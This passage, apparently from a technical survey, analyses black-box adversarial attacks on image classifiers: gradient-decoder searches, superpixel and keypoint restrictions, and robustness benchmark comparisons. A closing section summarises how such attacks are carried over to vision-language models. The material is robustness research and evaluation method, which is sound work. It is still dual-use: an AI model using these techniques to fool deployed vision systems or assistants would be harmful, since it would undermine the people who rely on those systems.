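For a perturbation of a given length, w·δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as w. It then equals the length of w times the length of δ. The shortest perturbation that closes the gap is therefore

δ* = (m / ‖w‖²) w,

and its length is m / ‖w‖.

In the earlier three-pixel example, the logits were 5.2 for A and 1 for B, so m is 4.2. Subtracting A's gradient from B's gives w = (2.5, 1.5, 2), and ‖w‖² is 12.5. The shortest perturbation is (0.84, 0.50, 0.67), with an L2 length of 1.19. Brightening pixels 1 and 3 fully also worked, but that perturbation has an L2 length of 1.41.

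Liu, Shi and colleagues treat the class with the smallest gap as the nearest, but a class with a larger gap can be closer. A gap of 2 with ‖w‖ = 1 puts the boundary 2 away, while a gap of 3 with ‖w‖ = 3 puts it only 1 away. Their conclusion still holds because w is the difference of two class gradients whichever class is nearest. With C classes there are only C gradients, so every such w lies in a subspace of at most C dimensions. For ImageNet, that is at most 1,000 of the 150,528 input dimensions.

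The result is correct for a linear network, but it does not give a black-box attacker a subspace to search. The gradients change from picture to picture, so each picture has its own subspace, and the subspaces of a few hundred pictures could together fill the whole space. To find the right one, the attacker would have to estimate the gradients, and the subspace was supposed to reduce the number of queries needed for that. An attacker who already knew the gradients would not need to search 1,000 dimensions, since the formula gives the answer directly.

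Real networks are not linear either. Liu, Shi and colleagues point out that each gradient step of an iterative attack still combines at most C class gradients. But these gradients change as the attack alters the picture, so a second step can leave the subspace of the first. After T steps, the bound is T × C dimensions. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 1,000 steps, which gives a bound of a million dimensions for ImageNet, more than the picture itself has. Under an L∞ limit, even the first step usually leaves the subspace spanned by the class gradients, because projected gradient descent keeps only the sign of each gradient component.

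The measurements in the paper concern a different quantity. Liu, Shi and colleagues treat each colour channel as a 224×224 matrix and compute its singular values. These show how many simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row, the matrix needs. That number is the matrix's rank. It has little to do with the dimension of a subspace of perturbations:

- Brightening the pixels along one diagonal gives a matrix of full rank, 224. Yet this perturbation and all its multiples form a subspace with a single dimension.
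- Brightening any single pixel gives a matrix of rank 1. Yet the perturbations of this kind together span every dimension of the picture.

In one test, they kept only the largest 20% of the singular values of each perturbation, and the median L2 distance rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Removing singular values can only reduce this distance, so the attack must have adjusted the result afterwards, but the paper does not explain this adjustment. A matrix with 45 of its 224 singular values still takes about 18,000 numbers to describe, or 54,000 for three channels, which is more than a third of the original count.

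### Borrowing another network's gradients

The attack that Liu, Shi and colleagues built does not depend on this theory. It assumes that different networks have similar gradients, and learns a decoder from a network the attacker can download:

1. It takes about 9,000 auxiliary pictures and computes the gradient of a reference network, DenseNet-121, on each.
2. It makes a saliency map for each picture with Grad-CAM or a similar method, and multiplies the gradient by the map. This weakens the gradient in areas that contributed little to the reference network's answer.
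3. It trains an autoencoder to reproduce both the original gradient and the weighted one.
4. During the attack, it draws short random vectors, decodes them into full-size perturbations and uses these wherever the original attack would have used random noise.

The autoencoder halves the width and height four times, reducing a 224×224 image to a 14×14 grid. Each grid position holds several activations, but the paper doesn't state how many, so the size of the searched space is unknown. The decoder isn't linear, so an average of its outputs may not be a possible output itself. The gradient estimate in HopSkipJump is such an average, so the restriction is looser than "subspace" implies.

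The table gives median L2 distances before and after adding the decoder, with Grad-CAM as the saliency method. CUB-200 is an image dataset of 200 bird species, Stanford Cars covers 196 types of car, and Sign-Opt is another label-only attack.

| Pictures and network | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, chosen class | Sign-Opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 1.63 → 1.07 | 4.14 → 2.78 | 5.57 → 1.71 |
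| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 2.05 → 1.40 | 6.50 → 5.84 | 5.32 → 2.46 |
| CUB-200, ResNet-50 | 2.64 → 0.82 | 9.14 → 3.64 | 3.05 → 0.55 |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-34 | 2.94 → 2.51 | 9.62 → 6.63 | 3.09 → 2.23 |

The decoder reduced the distance in every case. On CUB-200, the original HopSkipJump needed about 10,000 queries to lower robust accuracy to 0.66, meaning it had found an adversarial image within an L2 distance of 2 for 34% of the pictures. With the decoder, it needed fewer than 1,000 queries. Against a CUB-200 network trained to resist attacks, the decoder reduced the median distance from 2.95 to 0.88.

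Most of these figures come from only 100 pictures per network, drawn from 20 classes, although Liu, Shi and colleagues also ran the attacks on 1,000 pictures for the vision transformer. The drop from 2.64 to 0.82 is too large to be sampling noise, but smaller differences are less reliable. When the researchers varied the number of auxiliary pictures, the distance on a CUB-200 network was 0.72 with 1,000 pictures, 0.79 with 3,000, 0.72 with 6,000 and 0.58 with 9,000. More training data should not make the attack worse, so the rise at 3,000 is probably noise.

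The results do not fit the class-gradient theory well. CUB-200 and Stanford Cars have almost the same number of classes, so the theory gives them almost the same bound. Yet HopSkipJump's distance fell by 69% on CUB-200 and by 15% on Stanford Cars.

The source of the auxiliary pictures also mattered less than the theory suggests. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch, the original attack reached 1.81. With LIME as the saliency method, the decoder reduced this to 0.58 when the auxiliary pictures came from ImageNet, and to 0.75 when they were all faces. The decoder can hardly learn the gradients of bird classes at a particular bird photograph from gradients computed on faces. It more likely learns general properties of gradients, such as how they cluster and how smoothly they vary.

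Low-frequency waves capture some of the same properties without training, but the paper does not test HopSkipJump with them. The closest comparison uses the score-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues with its enlarged grid. The decoder reduced that attack's median distance on CUB-200 from 11.18 to 2.73. This baseline looks weak, however, because HopSkipJump reached 2.64 without a decoder or access to scores.

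Liu, Shi and colleagues tested one linear alternative, principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that explain most of the variation in a set of examples. They extracted 9,024 components from the reference gradients, but HopSkipJump did about as well with these as without them. They conclude that a linear method cannot capture the structure of the gradients.

That conclusion is too strong, because 9,000 gradients can span at most 9,000 dimensions. Asking for 9,024 components therefore keeps every direction in the data, including the noise, without filtering any out. By QEBA's formula, a subspace of this size helps only if it contains more than about a quarter of the target's gradient. Li, Xu and colleagues also built a subspace from the principal components of other networks' gradients, and found that this subspace, their enlarged grid and their cosine waves all clearly improved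 on HopSkipJump. A fairer test would compare the autoencoder with a few hundred or a few thousand components, chosen from a much larger set of gradients.

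## What a restricted search can miss

When a restricted search fails, it may be because none of the changes it allows produces an adversarial image, in which case more queries would be wasted. It is also possible that one of them does, but the search did not reach it in time. The table shows what some of the methods exclude and the clearest measurement of how much this limits them.

| Search | Changes it excludes | Measured cost |
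|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Any brightening short of full brightness | L2 distance of 3.04 on digits, compared with 1.71 for a version with smaller steps |
| Keypoint sampling | In practice, pixels far from every keypoint | None published |
| Superpixels, 1,000 queries | Opposite signs for neighbouring pixels in a region | None published |
| Saliency mask | The background | 93.6% success, compared with 95.5% without the mask |
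| Three scratches | Scattered pixels and faint patterns | 97.9% success, compared with 99.9% for free pixels |
| 2,352 low-frequency waves | Single pixels and fine textures | L2 distance about 1.6 times as large |

These drawbacks look small, but the networks tested had no special training to resist attacks. Such networks have so many adversarial images that almost any search finds one.

### The price in distance

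For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives the effect of a restriction. As before, let m be the correct class's lead over a rival, and let w be the rival's gradient minus the correct class's gradient. Let V be the subspace of permitted changes, and let P_V w be the part of w that lies in V. If V contains only changes to certain pixels, P_V w equals w at those pixels and zero elsewhere.

A change δ reaches the boundary when w·δ equals m. The part of w at right angles to V adds nothing to this product, so for any δ in V,

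w·δ = (P_V w)·δ ≤ ‖P_V w‖ × ‖δ‖.

The smallest permitted change that works therefore has length

m / ‖P_V w‖.

Without the restriction the length is m / ‖w‖, so the restriction multiplies the distance by ‖w‖ / ‖P_V w‖.

In the three-pixel example, m was 4.2, w was (2.5, 1.5, 2) and the shortest perturbation had a length of 1.19. If only pixels 1 and 3 may change, ‖P_V w‖ is 3.20 and the length rises to 1.31. If only pixels 2 and 3 may change, the formula gives 1.68, but pixel 3 would have to be brighter than white. Turning both pixels fully white does not change the class, so this restriction excludes every adversarial image. The formula ignores the limits on pixel values, so it can make a restriction look less severe than it is.

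A random subspace with k of the d dimensions contains, on average, a fraction k/d of the squared length of the gradient w. Searching only in that subspace therefore multiplies the distance by about √(d/k), which is 12.3 for 1,000 of 150,528 dimensions. If a subspace contains half of the squared length, the distance is multiplied by only √2, or 1.41, however few dimensions the subspace has.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that the √(d/k) rule is accurate for linear classifiers with high probability, especially when k is at least 250. They extend it to networks whose class boundaries are nearly flat, though a smaller subspace requires a flatter boundary. They tested the rule on four networks, using 1,000 pictures for each and random subspaces with as few as a hundredth of the dimensions. The average distance was never more than 10% above the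 prediction.

A perturbation many times larger than the minimum can still be invisible if the minimum is tiny. Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation entirely from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in different sizes and positions. The picture had 228 times as many dimensions as the subspace, so the rule predicts a perturbation about 15 times the minimum size. The altered picture fooled the network and looked the same as the original.

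Low-frequency waves do much better than random patterns. The next table compares the √(d/k) rule with the white-box test by Guo, Frank and Weinberger. The distances in the last column come from the squared errors in that test.

| Numbers to choose | Random subspace, predicted distance | Low-frequency waves, measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,352 | 8 times the minimum | 1.6 times |
| 588 | 16 times | 2.4 times, with 95.5% success |
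| 147 | 32 times | 2.4 times, with 56% success |

The last two measurements are probably too low because they leave out the pictures on which the attack failed. If the network is roughly linear over these distances, the figure of 1.6 means that the 2,352 waves account for about 40% of the squared gradient, although they make up less than 2% of the dimensions. Willmott and colleagues' repeated tile has 3,072 numbers. Unless the gradient also tends to repeat from one tile to the next, the tile is no better than a random subspace, and the predicted distance is seven times the minimum.

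A mask increases the distance needed to change the classification more under L∞ than under L2. Under an L∞ limit, each value inside the mask can move by the full ε, so the smallest ε that works is m divided by the sum of the absolute values of w inside the mask. A mask that covers 35% of the picture and contains a typical share of the gradient multiplies the L2 distance by 1.7 and the L∞ distance by 2.9.

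A picture's own structure can be a poor guide to the gradient. Liu and colleagues compared their decoder, which learns from another network's gradients, with an older label-only attack. The older attack splits each picture into a simple background and a sparse foreground and changes only the foreground. On EfficientNet, the median L2 distance was 1.40 with the decoder and 16.33 with the older attack. HopSkipJump, which does not restrict the search, reached 2.05 on the same network. The search methods also differ, so the restriction may not explain the whole gap.

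### A patch without keypoints

A keypoint search can fail completely. Suppose a network classifies a 224×224 greyscale photograph as "day" if the average brightness of a 10×10 patch of sky is above 0.5, and as "night" otherwise. If every pixel in the patch has a brightness of 0.503, the patch has no contrast, so SIFT finds no keypoints there.

This photograph is extremely close to an adversarial image. Turning any one of the 100 pixels black lowers the average to 0.498 and changes the answer to "night". Darkening the whole patch by one level out of 256 also changes the answer, and nobody would notice the difference.

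Suppose the photograph has one keypoint with a size of 8 pixels, and each query turns one more pixel black or white at random. The table shows how long different searches would take on average at 1,000 queries a second.

| Where the search picks pixels | Average queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, with equal probability | 1,000 | 1 second |
| Around a keypoint 40 pixels from the patch | 700,000 | 12 minutes |
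| Around a keypoint 80 pixels from the patch | 1.3×10^21 | 40 billion years |
| Only within 24 pixels of either keypoint | No limit is enough | Never |

In the last row, w is zero at every permitted pixel, so ‖P_V w‖ is zero and no permitted change has any effect. Soft guidance eventually reaches the patch, but it can take too long to be of practical use. Tree search would not help, because it learns only from the changes it has tried, and none of the changes near the keypoint affects the answer. A real photograph usually has many keypoints, so few areas would be this far from all of them.

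Superpixel Attack would solve this example with its first query, which darkens the whole picture. But it would struggle with a network that adds and subtracts alternating pixel values in a chessboard pattern. Changing a whole region by the same amount would have almost no effect on that network, while changing one pixel could be enough to fool it.

Real networks use far more of the picture than one patch, but changes to the background alone can still fool them, as Dai found.

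### Patterns that people do not notice

Keypoints and saliency masks mark places that stand out, at least to a detector, but a network may rely on patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call these patterns non-robust features. Here "feature" has a third meaning, which is any pattern in the data that helps to predict the class. A feature is non-robust if it predicts the class well on ordinary pictures but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class.

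The main evidence comes from an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. The researchers slightly alter a picture of a dog, for example, until a trained network classifies it as a cat, then label it "cat". They do this for a whole dataset with randomly chosen classes and train a new network on the result. Most of the labels look wrong to a person, yet the new network learns to classify unaltered pictures, so the perturbations must contain patterns that are genuinely predictive of the classes.

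Later papers dispute parts of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the patterns are less useful than they seem, because a network can't learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that some adversarial images use non-robust features but argues that others are "adversarial bugs", which come from blind spots in one network's weights.

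Another explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features interfere with one another, so an attacker can affect one by making small changes to many unrelated ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents experiments on toy models in which changing superposition changes robustness, and vice versa. The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that networks trained to resist attacks represent fewer features. On artificial data where the researchers knew which features were non-robust, the networks dropped exactly those features, which leaves less need for superposition.

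On any of these accounts, people noticing a spot is a weak reason to search there, but keypoints and masks aren't necessarily in the wrong places. Non-robust features are hard to see because they are faint, and a faint pattern can lie on a dog's fur as easily as on the grass behind it. Xiang and colleagues' test with animal pictures is consistent with this, since random search succeeded almost as often in random areas as on the main object.

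The distinction between features and bugs matters more for attacks that use another network's gradients. Two networks trained on similar pictures can learn the same non-robust features, so the gradients of one can guide an attack on the other. A bug that exists only in the target network's weights won't show up in the other network's gradients, so a search that relies heavily on them could miss it.

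### What a stronger attack finds

Comparing a restricted search with a stronger attack on the same network gives a minimum for how much the search misses. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of three attacks that use gradients and one that does not, Square Attack. Oe and colleagues took their 19 networks from RobustBench and used the same settings, with 5,000 ImageNet pictures and changes of up to 4/255.

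One of these networks is a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained in 2020 to resist attacks. It classifies 64.02% of unaltered pictures correctly. Superpixel Attack with 1,000 queries lowers its accuracy to 49.84%, and AutoAttack lowers it to 34.96%. Out of 5,000 pictures, Superpixel Attack fails on about 744 that have adversarial images within the limit.

The last column of the table divides the drop in accuracy under Superpixel Attack by the drop under AutoAttack.

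| Network | No attack | Superpixel Attack, 1,000 queries | AutoAttack | Superpixel drop as share of AutoAttack drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76.52% | 12.72% | 0.00% | 83% |
| ResNet-18, Salman | 52.92% | 38.02% | 25.32% | 54% |
| ResNet-50, Salman | 64.02% | 49.84% | 34.96% | 49% |
| Swin-L, attack-resistant | 78.92% | 70.10% | 59.56% | 46% |
| XCiT-S12, attack-resistant | 72.34% | 60.34% | 41.78% | 39% |

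On all 18 attack-resistant networks, the share is between 39% and 54%. Superpixel Attack therefore misses about half or more of the vulnerable pictures on these networks, where a tester most needs a reliable answer.

The weaker attack may be enough to tell which of two networks is more robust, but not to measure how robust a network is. Both attacks rank the 19 networks in almost the same order, and they disagree only about networks whose accuracies under AutoAttack are within two percentage points of each other.

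*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's changes are unrealistically strong at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. Even simple detectors caught almost all of the pictures AutoAttack altered, while other attacks had similar success rates and were much harder to detect. The paper also argues that gradient-based attacks become easier to detect on larger pictures. These objections are a good reason not to use AutoAttack's figures to estimate the risk to a system that screens its inputs. They have no bearing on the 744 pictures, because an adversarial image exists whether or not a detector would catch it.

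### Restriction, queries and access

The gap between 49.84% and 34.96% has several possible causes. Superpixel Attack changes whole regions, is limited to 1,000 queries and has no access to gradients. AutoAttack has none of these limits, so the comparison alone does not show how much of the gap comes from restricting the search to whole regions.

The number of queries clearly matters. Superpixel Attack reduced the accuracy of Salman's ResNet-50 to 55.56% after 100 queries and to 49.84% after 1,000, a further drop of 5.72 points. If every further tenfold increase had the same effect, matching AutoAttack would take about 400,000 queries. This is a crude guess, since the gains could easily shrink.

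Gupta and colleagues make a similar comparison for STROKE. They tried to make a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, choose a particular wrong class by adding marks that covered about 1% of the picture. They succeeded 43.2% of the time with 5,000 queries and 69.6% with 10,000. The marks and the access to the model were the same, so many of the failures at 5,000 queries were due to the query limit.

An attacker who sees exact class scores can estimate the gradient by finite differences, so more queries can also largely make up for a lack of access. But no number of queries can remove a hard restriction on the search.

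At 1,000 queries, the superpixels probably help more than they hurt. An attack that estimated derivatives one dimension at a time would cover less than 1% of the picture. The other black-box attacks in the test, which use squares or bands, did worse on this network, leaving its accuracy between 53.04% and 56.92%. A restriction hurts when the attacker has enough queries or information to use the changes it excludes.

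A tester could measure this handicap directly by giving a gradient attack access to Salman's ResNet-50 but restricting it to the same regions as Superpixel Attack. Any difference from AutoAttack's result would mostly reflect the restriction, while any difference from Superpixel Attack's would reflect differences in queries and access to the model. Oe and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Reading a failed search

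If an attack leaves 49.84% of the tested pictures correctly classified, the network's true robust accuracy on them is at most 49.84%. The result doesn't rule out any lower value, including zero.

A failed random search puts a statistical limit on the share of candidates that are adversarial. If that share is p, the probability that N independent draws include no adversarial image is (1 − p)^N. For 1,000 draws, this probability falls below 5% once p is more than about 0.3%, so the tester can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of the candidates are adversarial. But 0.3% of the 8.7×10^25 five-pixel changes counted earlier is still about 2.6×10^23 images.

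The statement also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from. If the samples cluster around keypoints, they support a claim about the area near those keypoints but almost none about areas with few keypoints, such as the sky.

One remedy is to widen the search space in stages and record the smallest distance found at each stage. If the distance keeps falling, the smaller spaces excluded closer adversarial images, as happened in Guo, Frank and Weinberger's test with waves. If the distance levels off, the restriction may no longer matter, or the search may have become too weak for the larger space. A gradient attack can help distinguish these two cases.

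Testers can also combine attacks that miss different adversarial images, and count a picture as robust only if every attack fails. In the sky example, using a keypoint search and a region search together would avoid the worst failure. Combining gradient attacks with black-box ones is particularly useful because some defences make gradients uninformative without making the network much more robust. Croce and colleagues exclude many such defences from their ranking. They invite others to submit attacks designed for a particular network, and aim to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

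Even a combination of attacks covers only the kinds of change that its designers thought of. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) presents an attack that searches over written instructions for an image editor, with at most 100 queries per picture. It scores each instruction by how far the edited picture moves towards a wrong class. An instruction such as "make it foggy" could change nearly every pixel by far more than 4/255, so a picture that survives every attack within that limit may still be misclassified after such an edit.

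A useful report of a failed search would state the changes the search allowed, the distance limit, the number of queries and the attacker's access. It would present the result as an upper limit on robustness.

### Vision-language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Many current systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and a written request and reply in words. No published work appears to test keypoint, superpixel, saliency-mask or drawn-mark searches on the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. Even STROKE, from October 2026, has results only for image classifiers. It succeeded on 98.4% of pictures with Swin-B and 99.6% with ConvNeXt-B, both recent designs.

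The closest test is on CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) uses CLIP as a classifier by comparing each picture with ten phrases of the form "a photo of a [class name]". On 300 pictures, with perturbation limits of 8/255 and 16/255, it compares fresh random perturbations with two ways of modifying earlier ones. It does not use image features to restrict the search, and it reports measures from its own theory instead of success rates. CLIP also returns a score for each phrase, so the attacker's task is much the same as with an ordinary classifier.

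Attacks on models that write full replies mostly make the search easier in other ways. Like related work, *V-Attack* (2025) designs the perturbation on substitute models and then applies it to the target. It works on activations inside the substitute, not on structures in the picture. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses gradients from only the part of the model that processes pictures. For Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small open model, this took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model could run for more than 20 minutes without success. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) shows that a search without gradients can also work on such models, although it took 10 to 30 hours.

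Vision-language models often use a vision transformer to process images, and restricted searches have fooled many classifiers of that type, so vision-language models are unlikely to be immune. It is harder to predict how many queries a restricted search would save, because a written reply has no single correct label and may come without scores. An attacker would first have to decide what counts as a wrong answer and find a way to measure whether a change to the image has brought the model closer to giving it.
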